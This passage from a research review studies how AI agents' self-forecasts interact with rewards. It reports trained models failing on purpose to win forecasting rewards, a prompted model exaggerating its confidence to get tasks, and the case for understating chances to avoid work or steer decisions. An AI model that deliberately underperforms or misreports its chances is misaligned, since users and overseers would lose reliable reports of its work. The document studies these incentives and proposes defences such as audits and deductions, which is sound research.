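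The doubled Brier penalty had a subtler effect on the modified HotpotQA. Compared with training on success only, it lowered accuracy from 0.63 to 0.53 on easy questions, from 0.43 to 0.23 on medium ones and from 0.21 to 0.10 on hard ones. The model was most likely to give up where its chances of success were lowest, as the threshold of one half would suggest. Some users might welcome giving up on the hard questions, since it's reasonable to admit ignorance when the relevant passages are missing, but it's harder to defend on the easy ones, where the model had everything it needed.

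A developer could easily have missed the problem. Overall accuracy rose slightly during training, from 27.9% to 28.6%, because the model improved on easy questions while getting worse on the others. The usual measures of forecast quality were also better than with the single Brier penalty, with an AUROC of 0.89 instead of 0.75 and an average Brier loss of 0.12 instead of 0.20. Failures from giving up are very easy to predict, so a model that often gives up will score well on these measures. The average of success minus the Brier loss did show the damage, falling from 0.21 to 0.17. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained only for success would also show it.

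But Qwen 2.5 didn't always exploit a reward that favoured failing. The doubled penalty hardly changed its accuracy on BigMath or the original HotpotQA, but its accuracy on DeepMath collapsed. The model could learn to answer about two thirds of the questions in BigMath and the original HotpotQA, well above the break-even point of one half, but only 42% in DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA. Yet on the hardest third of BigMath, the reward of the model trained with the doubled penalty averaged about −0.10 per question, so it would have done better by giving up on all of them. Perhaps it rarely tried giving up, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows sometimes. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

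Results for the other models were also mixed. On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled penalty lowered Qwen 3's accuracy from 44% to 37%. Qwen 3 also declined to answer 53% of the hard questions, as judged by another language model, compared with 6% after training on success only. On DeepMath, the models trained with the doubled Brier and logarithmic penalties did better than the one trained on success only, but that comparison is unreliable because the success-only model formatted many of its answers badly. Gemma 4's accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell from 40% to 30% with the doubled Brier penalty but didn't fall with the full logarithmic one, although in theory the logarithmic penalty should create a stronger incentive to fail on purpose.

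A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the reward encourages failure. The reward that gives equal weight to all of Kalai and colleagues' bets meets all three conditions, but Qwen 2.5 reached only 26% accuracy on DeepMath with it, compared with 42% when rewarded for success only. The equal-weight reward encourages improvement only weakly when the chance of success is low, which may have slowed learning on difficult problems. Qwen 3 reached 74% on the same dataset with the same reward, so Qwen 2.5's poor result could also be an accident of one training run.

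Overall, these experiments support the theory's main practical advice, which is to make success worth at least as much as the largest forecasting penalty. They tested small models on single questions, with reasoning mode switched off in the models that had one. An agent working on a long task has many more ways to fail, and most are less conspicuous than answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, as Qwen 2.5 often did.

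### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

An agent's forecast can also affect the outcome without changing how hard the agent works. If the agent says it has a 40% chance of fixing a bug, an engineer might write clearer instructions or offer a hint, which would raise that chance. Researchers call a forecast performative when making it changes the outcome. For example, a forecast of a bank run may cause people to withdraw their money.

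Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses the Brier score when a higher forecast makes success more likely, perhaps because people put more resources into projects that seem likely to succeed. Suppose that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of success by 0.2 points. If an honest forecast would be 30%, the forecaster does best by stating 23%, which lowers the true chance to 29%. If an honest forecast would be 70%, it does best by stating 77%. Expected Brier scores are better when the outcome is more predictable, so the forecaster gains by moving its forecast further from 50%. On hard tasks, this proper scoring rule therefore rewards understating the chance of success.

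The engineer who helps when the agent sounds doubtful has the opposite effect, because a lower forecast then raises the chance of success. To extend the same calculation to this case, suppose each percentage point taken off the forecast adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success. Under the Brier score alone, an agent whose honest forecast would be 70% does best by stating 67%. If it also gets one point of reward for success, its best forecast is 60%, because the extra help raises its chance to 72%. So even if an agent never gains by failing on purpose, its reward can still encourage it to understate its chances when a low forecast attracts help.

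Chan suggests auditing forecasters and penalising them for misreporting. Audits bring the forecast that most benefits the forecaster closer to the truth, but no finite penalty makes it exactly honest if the developer keeps using the proper scoring rule. Paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying only on audits does work if the auditor can find out what the honest forecast would have been. For an AI agent, a developer could estimate this by running the task many times, but an agent that failed on purpose in those runs too would pass the audit.

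In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They show that under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. With the Brier score and two possible outcomes, the error can be up to half the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the chance of the outcome by 0.2 points, the forecast could be off by up to 10 points.

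When the outcome is either success or failure, the developer can make this error as small as they like by choosing a different proper score, as long as they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with this guarantee penalizes misreporting much more heavily at some forecasts than at others. Suppose that a one-point change in the forecast moves the chance of success by up to half a point, and the developer wants forecasts accurate to within one point. With the exponential scores that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the penalty for misreporting must be about 65 times as large near 67% as near 50%. An agent trained this way might learn to forecast well in one part of the range and badly in another.

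With three or more possible outcomes, any proper score the developer chooses will reward an inaccurate forecast in some situations, and the unavoidable error grows with the forecaster's influence over the outcome. For example, an agent faces eleven outcomes if it states a probability for each number of bugs it might fix out of ten, compared with two if it forecasts whether it will fix a single bug.

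An agent may also have several honest forecasts to choose from. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under the Brier score, the system's expected loss would be 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for either of the others, so it has a reason to avoid 60% but no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. Adding a reward for good outcomes would at least give it a reason to publish the 10% forecast.

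### Forecasts that steer a decision

If the trouble comes from how people respond to a forecast, the forecaster could state a separate probability for each response, such as "70% if I work alone, 85% if you give me a failing test." *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Each conditional probability then stays the same whatever the forecaster says, so there is always a correct answer. Without this separation, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if policymakers prevent a Covid-19 outbreak whenever many cases are forecast, and do nothing when few are forecast, both kinds of forecast will be wrong.

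But having a correct answer doesn't give the forecaster a reason to state it. Suppose an engineer can fix a bug by rewriting a function, which has a 50% chance of working, or by patching it, which has a 25% chance. She will choose whichever method the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, she rewrites the function, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If it understates the chance for the rewrite as 20%, she chooses the patch, and its expected score is about −0.19, which is better. Nobody will discover the false forecast, because nobody tries the rewrite. The forecaster has no stake in the bug, but it lowballs the rewrite because it gains when people choose something easier to predict. The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm that Boeken and colleagues rework with the Brier score.

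*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this incentive by making forecasters compete. Two or more forecast each option, and each one's reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. An easier task raises everyone's score equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the engineer towards it. The engineer acts on the most favourable forecast she receives for each option. If two forecasters both put the rewrite at 20%, either can gain by switching to an honest 50%. The engineer then chooses the rewrite, and the honest forecaster scores 0.09 more than its rival on average.

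Hudson proves that in any equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts), the engineer chooses the best option and every forecaster is honest about it. The forecasters have no incentive to be honest about the options she rejects. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for current agents. In a toy environment, training models on this competitive reward made their forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

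If the engineer cares only about success, a simpler solution needs only one forecaster. Under the *p*² reward, an honest forecaster expects 0.25 if the engineer chooses the rewrite and about 0.06 if she chooses the patch, so its expected reward is highest when she chooses the option most likely to work. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the forecaster is rewarded for how well the decision turns out, plus a proper score too small to outweigh the difference between the best option and the next best. As with deliberate failure, the reward for the outcome has to outweigh the reward for predicting it. Hudson's method is more useful when a developer can't easily specify which outcomes are better.

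### When the forecaster does the task

Most of this work on performative forecasts assumes that the forecaster influences the outcome only through what it says. Oesterheld and colleagues treat agents that change the world after making a forecast as a separate problem. Their impossibility results still apply to an agent that does the task itself, since being able to fail on purpose doesn't make honesty easier to reward. Their solution for two outcomes uses exponential scores, which come in two mirror-image versions. Either version would keep forecasts close to honest if the forecaster couldn't affect the task directly, but the choice matters when the agent does the task itself. In one version, an honest agent's expected reward always rises with its chance of success, so the score also meets the conditions set by Tan and colleagues. In the other, the expected reward always falls as the chance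 of success rises, so the agent gains by failing.

Competition between forecasters can make matters worse, because a forecaster that also does the work can gain by failing on purpose. Suppose a worker and an outside forecaster are each rewarded with the other's Brier loss minus their own. If both put the chance of fixing a bug at 70%, each expects a reward of zero. If the worker instead forecasts 0% and fails on purpose, its own loss is zero and its rival's is 0.49, so it gains 0.49. The rival might learn to expect this and forecast 0% too, but the worker would then gain just as much on average by forecasting 70% and doing its best, so it benefits from being unpredictable. Hudson's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each option has a fixed chance of success. The forecasters should therefore be separate from the agent that does the work and have no share in its rewards.

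Another proposal from Boeken and colleagues seems to suit workers better, although they don't discuss workers. An agent that fails on purpose gains by eliminating the unavoidable part of its expected Brier loss, *p*(1 − *p*). If the developer penalises only the other part, the squared error (*q* − *p*)², an honest agent incurs no penalty whatever its chance of success, so failing no longer helps. Any reward for success then makes it worth trying. With the ordinary Brier score, the reward has to be at least as large as the maximum penalty.

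The difficulty is that the developer doesn't know *p*. But by running the same task *n* times under the same conditions and finding the share of successes, *s*, the developer can estimate the squared error as

(*s* − *q*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

If an agent succeeds in seven runs out of ten, this gives a penalty of about 0.07 for a forecast of 40% and −0.02 for a forecast of 70%. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many batches is correct. Two runs are enough for the incentive to work, though estimates from so few runs are very noisy. The runs also have to be independent. If the agent could coordinate them so that exactly seven out of ten succeeded every time, a forecast of 70% would always earn the 0.02 bonus. With a weak enough reward for success, the agent could again gain by failing some runs on purpose.

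## What changes when the forecast decides whether the agent gets the task?

Suppose an engineer delegates a bug to a coding agent only if the agent puts its chance of success at 60% or more. The forecast then affects both the agent's accuracy score and whether it gets the job. An agent that believes its chance is 50% can get the job by stating 60%, which worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.1², or 0.01. If the job is worth more than that to the agent, it gains by exaggerating.

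An agent that believes its chance of success is 70% but would rather avoid the task can state 59%. This would worsen its expected score by about 0.012 if anyone scored the forecast, but a declined task has no outcome to score it against.

### How far a threshold moves forecasts

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the general condition for exaggeration. If getting the job is worth *b* points to the agent and the developer multiplies the Brier penalty by *k*, the agent gains by overstating its chance of success by *d* whenever *b* is greater than *kd*². For example, if *k* is 1 and an agent must state 60% to get the job, a job worth 0.09 points gives every agent with a chance between 30% and 60% a reason to state 60%. To narrow that range from 30 percentage points to three, the developer would have to make the penalty 100 times as large. The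 developer would also have to make success worth 100 times as much, or some agents would gain by failing on purpose.

An agent may want to avoid a job even if it doesn't mind the work, because avoiding the job also avoids the score. Suppose the developer penalizes the agent by its Brier loss on delegated tasks and applies no penalty when it withholds a task. An agent that has a 70% chance of success and reports it honestly expects a penalty of 0.21 if it gets the job. Even if doing the job is worth 0.09 to the agent, it does better by stating 59% and being turned down.

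If the developer instead awards one point minus the Brier loss for each delegated task, the agent with the 70% chance benefits from getting the task. So does an agent with a 20% chance, whose expected score is 0.68 if it states 60%. Adding a constant to every score usually doesn't affect incentives, but here it can turn understatement into exaggeration because the forecast determines whether the agent receives a score at all.

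Selective labels are outcomes that people observe only for the cases they accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the examples of loans, school admissions and bail. A judge can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if she releases the defendant. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), when doctors establish who has a disease only among the patients they chose to test.

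When the engineer sees outcomes only for the tasks she delegates, a problem known as selective labels, an agent that understates its chances can look perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of fixing each of 200 bugs and wants to do only half of them. It states 70% on 100 bugs and 59% on the rest. The engineer delegates the first 100 and the agent fixes about 70 of them, so the forecasts she can check look accurate. She would find the 11-point understatement only by having the agent try the bugs she kept.

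### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues model the incentives at such a threshold with what they call the Confidence Game. An agent and a user interact for two rounds. In each round, the agent learns whether its task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. High-ability agents get easy tasks 80% of the time and low-ability agents 20% of the time. The agent then reports its chance of success as either 85% or 15%.

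The user decides whether to delegate, and her payoffs are in the same proportions as in the earlier bug-fix example, so she wants to delegate when the chance of success is above 60%. If she does, the agent collects the fee whether it succeeds or fails. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will bring in the most fees over the two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or how capable it is. She updates her beliefs after each report and, if she delegated, again after seeing the result.

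Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium, because a strategic agent would gain by abandoning it. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would take any report of 85% to mean that the task was easy, and would blame a failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim 85%, collect the fee, and fail without damaging its reputation. In the last round its reputation no longer matters, so it claims 85% on every task.

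A user who expects exaggeration may still delegate. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to have high or low ability. If strategic agents always claim 85%, tasks with that report succeed about 62% of the time, just enough to make delegation worthwhile. But a failure lowers her belief that the agent is honest from 50% to about 13%, so she won't delegate to it in the second round. Only honest agents admit that a task is hard in this case, so she trusts an agent more when it does.

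A strategic agent with a hard task must therefore weigh the current fee against the next one. How often it exaggerates depends on how secure its reputation is and how much weight it puts on the current fee. A weight of 0.5 means it values both fees equally.

| If the agent always claims 85% and the user delegates | When this is the agent's equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|
| She still trusts it after a failure | Always |
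| She trusts it after a success but not after a failure | When the current fee has a weight above 0.46 |
| She stops trusting it whatever happens | When the current fee has a weight above 0.5 |

The 0.46 comes from the 85% chance of failing on a hard task. Exaggerating earns the current fee for certain and loses the next one 85% of the time, so the agent gains from it when the current fee is worth more than 0.85 of the next. A more patient agent exaggerates on some hard tasks but not all. It can't stop completely, because the user would then go back to excusing failures as bad luck, and exaggerating would again carry no penalty.

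### When hiding an easy task pays

It is harder for the agent to profit from reporting a 15% chance of success on an easy task. It would lose the task, along with the fee and a good chance to improve its record. It gains only if the user treats a report of 15% at least as favourably as one of 85%, which means that she takes a low forecast as a sign that success is likely.

Honest agents make this difficult because they always report easy tasks as 85%. Strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only by claiming 85% more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. If the user believes that a share *h* of agents is honest, the difference between those two rates must be at least *h*/(1 − *h*). If *h* is one quarter, for example, the difference must be at least one third. The difference can't exceed 1, so *h* can't exceed one half. Arghal and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium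 where under-reporting affects the agent's earnings, the user believes honest agents are a minority, and strategic agents also exaggerate their chances on some hard tasks.

This kind of understatement is unusual because the low forecast is meant to win the agent the task. The more ordinary kind, meant to avoid the task, doesn't arise in the model because agents earn a fee for every delegated task and put no effort into the work. Arghal and colleagues contrast the model with a 2015 model by Camara and Dupuis, in which an expert's only reward is reputation. That expert advises against projects too often because doing so leaves the audience with less evidence about the expert. An AI agent could have a similar incentive if its developer judged it by its success rate on the tasks it accepted, since it could raise that rate by talking users out of all but the easiest work.

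### What a model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the strategic agent. They told it its true chance of success, the user's beliefs about it and the weight on each fee, and asked it to maximise its total fees. Before choosing a report, it had to give an estimate of what each option would earn in both rounds. They collected about 4,000 reports, covering 100 combinations of beliefs and weights.

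The model claimed an 85% chance of success on 56% of hard tasks and reported a 15% chance on about 2% of easy ones. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts. In 16 situations where the equilibrium is to exaggerate every time, it did so 72% of the time. One possible reason is that it said the user had about a 68% chance of accepting a report of 85%, in situations where she always would, and it underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. Its choices were sensible given those expectations. When it expected the two reports to earn different amounts, 95% of the time it chose the one it expected to earn more.

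The model hid an easy task only 33 times. In 32 of these cases, hiding it was the better choice by the model's own figures, nearly always because they predicted higher earnings in the next round after a low report. That prediction was usually wrong. Against the user in the game, 21 of the 33 choices were mistakes, five made no difference and seven were the best available.

The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and that its report didn't have to match the truth. So the 56% shows how the model played an assigned role, and is weak evidence of how often it would exaggerate without being told to maximise fees. The rate of exaggeration on hard tasks also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. In a sixth version, which gave only the basic payoffs, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth, and so understated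 its chances on easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues left those results out because the behaviour made no strategic sense. But anyone who saw only the reports could have mistaken this confusion for deliberate lowballing.

Real tasks are a harder test because the model has to estimate its own chances. Arghal and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once plainly and once as part of the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

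| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.90 or higher | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, mostly because accuracy fell by about six points, while confidence rose by less than four. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why the game made the answers worse, and several changes to the prompt didn't remove the effect. In the game, the model stated exactly 100% confidence in over half of its answers, so its confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is clearer evidence than the rise in overconfidence that the incentives affected the model's reports.

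### What exaggeration costs the user

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and every agent is strategic and reports as gpt-oss-120b did, claiming an 85% chance of success on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard ones. The agents would then succeed on 59.6% of the tasks for which they claimed 85%. That is just below the user's threshold, so she would do slightly better by doing every task herself.

Arghal and colleagues made a fuller estimate by combining the model's measured reports with the user in their theory. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to honest agents. If she knew how the agents report, she would recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the other 71%, because hard and easy tasks now come with the same report and she cannot tell them apart. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is better off with no agent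 unless at least 64% of agents have high ability.

Arghal and colleagues measured reports only in the first round. Their figures assume that strategic agents always claim 85% in the second, and that low-ability agents exaggerate as much as high-ability ones. In a smaller test, the model exaggerated about 11 percentage points less often when told it had low ability, so 68% is probably somewhat too high for this prompt. The other prompts led to larger losses, up to 85%.

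### Raising the threshold

An engineer who knows how much an agent values the job can allow for its exaggeration. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that she can sort agents perfectly by requiring a higher forecast than she needs. Under the Brier score, she adds the square root of the job's value to her true threshold. If she wants agents with a chance of success above 60% and the job is worth 0.09 points, she should add 0.3 and require a forecast of 90%.

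An agent with a 59% chance would have to exaggerate by 31 points to state 90%, which would worsen its score by 0.096, more than the job is worth. For an agent with a 61% chance, exaggerating by 29 points worsens the score by only 0.084, so it states 90% and gets the job. The right agents get the work, but every agent with a chance between 60% and 90% states 90%, so the engineer can't use those forecasts to decide how carefully to check the results.

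Setting a threshold also fails if the job is worth too much to the agent. Even a forecast of 100% worsens the score of an agent with a 60% chance by only 0.16 on average. If the job is worth more than that, no threshold keeps out agents whose chances are just below 60%. The calculation also assumes that the agent receives an accuracy score whether or not it gets the job, so someone must still find out how the agent would have done on tasks it wasn't given.

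### Cancelling the agent's stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a payment that removes the forecaster's motive to misreport. In its example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor chooses the hall. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, so that the gain and the deduction cancel and only the proper score remains. He proves that every payment that makes honesty the best policy has this form.

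If a coding agent values a job at 0.05 points, the developer would deduct 0.05 points whenever the agent's forecast gets it the job. The agent doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, as long as it can trust the developer to make the right deduction afterwards.

Even a small error in the deduction can leave a wide range of chances at which agents misreport. With no deduction, agents with a chance between about 38% and 60% are tempted to exaggerate. If the developer deducts 0.04 instead of 0.05, the remaining 0.01 still tempts those between 50% and 60%, so removing four fifths of the motive removes only about half of the range. If the developer deducts 0.06, getting the job leaves the agent 0.01 worse off, and agents with a chance between 60% and 70% gain by stating just under 60%. A developer who overestimates how much an agent wants the work can therefore cause it to understate its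 chances instead of exaggerating them.

Boutilier shows that when the developer is unsure of the agent's stake, the agent can't gain more from misreporting than twice the width of the developer's uncertainty. He also suggests using a score that penalises errors most heavily near the thresholds where decisions change. This approach is easiest when the stake comes from a reward that the developer designed, and much harder if the agent has picked up a general tendency to seek work, for example from training on users' approval, because nobody knows what a task is worth to it.

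The mayor will see whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony, but if the engineer fixes a bug herself, she won't see how the agent would have done on it. Cancelling the agent's stake therefore doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes.

### Trying some of the declined tasks

The engineer can get those outcomes by delegating a random sample of the tasks she would normally keep. Suppose she delegates one in 20 and multiplies the agent's score on each of them by 20. An agent that states 59% instead of 70% to get turned down still expects to lose 0.012, the same as if she scored every forecast. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) notes that when a forecast determines the decision, strictly rewarding honesty about every option requires giving every option some chance of being chosen.

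Random delegation sometimes requires the engineer to choose an option with a worse forecast. Hudson points out that people may not be able to commit to an option that is bad enough, and that very small probabilities require a lot of training data. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests having forecasters predict a related outcome that people will observe whatever they decide. For instance, a coding agent could forecast whether it will reproduce the bug in a short trial that the developer always runs. But an honest forecast of the trial helps only if the trial result is a good predictor of success on the whole task.

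Random checks are easier to run on AI agents than on people, because a developer can run a copy of the agent on a declined bug, score the result and discard the patch while the engineer relies on her own fix. The copy shouldn't know what the agent forecast. If it knew that the agent had stated 30% to avoid the bug, it could infer that this was a check, and under the Brier score alone it would score better by failing.

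### Audited scoring for groups of agents

Zhou and colleagues combine random checks with Boutilier's deduction for systems in which several agents compete for attention. Each agent proposes an answer and states its confidence, and a coordinator forwards the answers with the highest confidence. The coordinator audits a random sample of all the answers, including those it rejected, and scales up their scores to make up for the answers it didn't audit.

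The method also rewards each agent for the value of its own answer and deducts the value of the answers it displaces. Suppose there is room for one answer, a correct answer is worth 1 point, and an honest rival has stated a 70% chance of being right. An agent with a 50% chance can win the place by stating 71%, but it then expects to gain 0.5 points for its answer and lose 0.7 for displacing its rival. It ends up with an expected loss of 0.2 points and also loses a little of its accuracy score. An agent with a 90% chance would also do worse by understating its chance and letting the same rival win, because it would give up an expected gain of 0.2 points.

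Zhou and colleagues first tested whether such incentives affect real models by asking agents built on two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to restate their confidence in answers to 200 web-search queries. When the only reward was for being selected, average confidence was 22 points higher than with no reward, and 96% of the agents that could get selected by exaggerating did so. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the increase to seven points, but 52% still exaggerated enough to be selected.

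They then gave the models a tool that showed the expected payoff of every possible report, while leaving the choice to the model.

| Payment | Average distance from the agent's own belief | Agents that crossed the cutoff by misreporting | Queries on which the right agents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Boutilier's deduction and Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
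| Zhou and colleagues' full method | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Boutilier's simpler payment did at least as well as the full method on most of these measures. The full method did better in simulations where agents could calculate their payoffs only roughly. With moderate error, it reduced the share of reports that wrongly changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%. It also chose exactly the right agents more often when the coordinator misjudged the value of being selected by 5% (46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% under Boutilier's payment).

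These results show that models will report honestly when a tool's output indicates that honest reports earn more, but not that training a model on these payments would make it honest. Infrequent audits would also make training noisier. When the coordinator audited one answer in ten, it audited nobody in more than half of the rounds, and the payments varied 15 times as much as with full auditing in the search task and 30 times as much in a database task.

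### Giving the agent a share of the gain

With only one agent, the developer can avoid auditing declined tasks by rewarding the agent according to what the engineer gains from delegating. Suppose again that a bug fix is worth 10 to her, her effort costs 5 and the agent charges 1. Compared with doing the work herself, she gains 4 if the agent succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. The developer could set the agent's reward to a quarter of her gain or loss, so that it earns 1 point for a success, loses 1.5 for a failure and gets nothing for a declined task.

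An agent with a 70% chance then expects to gain 0.25 by getting the job, and one with a 50% chance expects to lose 0.25. Each has an incentive to give a forecast on the correct side of the 60% threshold, and this incentive is much stronger than the 0.01 that the Brier score provides. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proves a more general version of this result for advisers whose pay equals the value of the decision they recommend.

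This reward is equivalent to a single bet at 60%, so it is the same for a forecast of 61% as for one of 99% unless the developer adds small bets at higher thresholds. Below 60%, the agent would still have no reason to report an honest 50% rather than a false 10%, but the engineer does the work herself in either case.

Any other stake the agent has in the job would still need a deduction like Boutilier's. If the developer also subtracts 0.3 points for the computation a task uses, an agent with a 70% chance of success expects to lose 0.05 points by taking the bug. It does better by stating 59% to avoid the task, and the engineer loses a worthwhile delegation unless she would have had to pay for that computation herself.

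## Do current agents overstate or understate their chances?

Most published tests find that agents overstate their chances of success, often by 20 percentage points or more, even when they gain nothing from a high forecast. Understatement appears in a few cases, mostly in recent models. Several results suggest that forecasts depend more on how hard a task looks than on how capable the agent is. The same way of forecasting can therefore make a weak agent look overconfident and a strong one look underconfident.

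### Before the work

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately had them attempt each task. When asking for forecasts, the researchers warned that a model might later have to solve any problem it said it could solve, and that failing would be "a very costly mistake", so a model that took this seriously had a reason to understate its chances. Every model still expected to solve more tasks than it did. Among the Claude models, overconfidence shrank as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most of the models did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

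More recent tests use longer tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied agents that type terminal commands to configure systems, fix code or process data. They compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B (Qwen3.5-9B after further training on terminal tasks). Each model estimated its chance of success on each task five times from the task description alone. It also attempted each task up to 32 times, so the researchers could compare its average estimate with its measured success rate.

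| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Average forecast | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easier tasks | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| 89 harder tasks | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 |

The average forecasts here are the success rates plus the published gaps. On the harder tasks, all three models' forecasts fell by nearly as much as their success rates, so the forecasts reflected the added difficulty reasonably well. They reflected each model's own ability much less well: on the easier tasks, the models' success rates differed by up to 31 points, but their forecasts by only nine. The extra training that produced Tmax-9B raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average forecast by three, so the model became less overconfident mainly because it solved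 more tasks.

GLM-5.2's forecasts on the easier tasks were the best in this test, with a Brier score of 0.21. It would have scored slightly better, about 0.20 (0.73 × 0.27), if it had stated its actual success rate of 73% every time, although it would have needed to know that rate.

Kaddour and colleagues found larger gaps on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. They collected forecasts before and after the work, and also asked for a second review in which the model had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

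| Model | Success rate | Forecast before the work | Estimate after reviewing the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini's forecasts before the work had a Brier score of 0.77, almost the same as if it had stated 100% every time. Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models tell good patches from bad ones. All three ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review, although with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. One explanation is that a patch can look plausible and still be wrong. For example, one agent put the chance of success at 45% before the work because it wasn't sure of the name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent saw a tidy implementation and said 82%, but the patch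 failed.

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their average estimate by 12 to 15 points, so the wording of a question can affect how overconfident a model appears. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches. A developer could have done as well or better by correcting the ordinary estimates with a formula. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that looking for bugs gave them some useful information, but this too could be chance.

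### During the work

To test whether forecasts improve as an agent learns more about a task, Kaddour and colleagues showed a copy of the model the agent's work in progress. Between one quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average forecast fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. This made the forecasts less overconfident overall but not more informative, because they fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

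The 17% forecast is the understatement mentioned earlier, since Opus 4.5 succeeded 27% of the time. But when a copy of the model reviewed the finished patches, its average estimate was back up to 61%. The low forecasts may therefore have come from seeing unfinished code rather than from a low estimate of the model's ability.

Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked the working agent itself. They gave ten models tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and asked for a forecast of success after every tool call, up to 70 calls. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve, which at first improved their ranking of the tasks by likelihood of success. Then their confidence slowly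 rose on the tasks they would fail, and the ranking ended up worse than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

It isn't clear why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, and an agent in the middle of a job may judge its progress differently from a copy that reads a record of the job.

In the prompt for the SWE-bench experiment, the researchers also told the agents that they were being evaluated on their forecasts, not their success, but still asked them to try their best. An agent that cared only about the evaluation could have forecast failure and then failed on purpose. The forecasts stayed high, which suggests that this didn't happen much.

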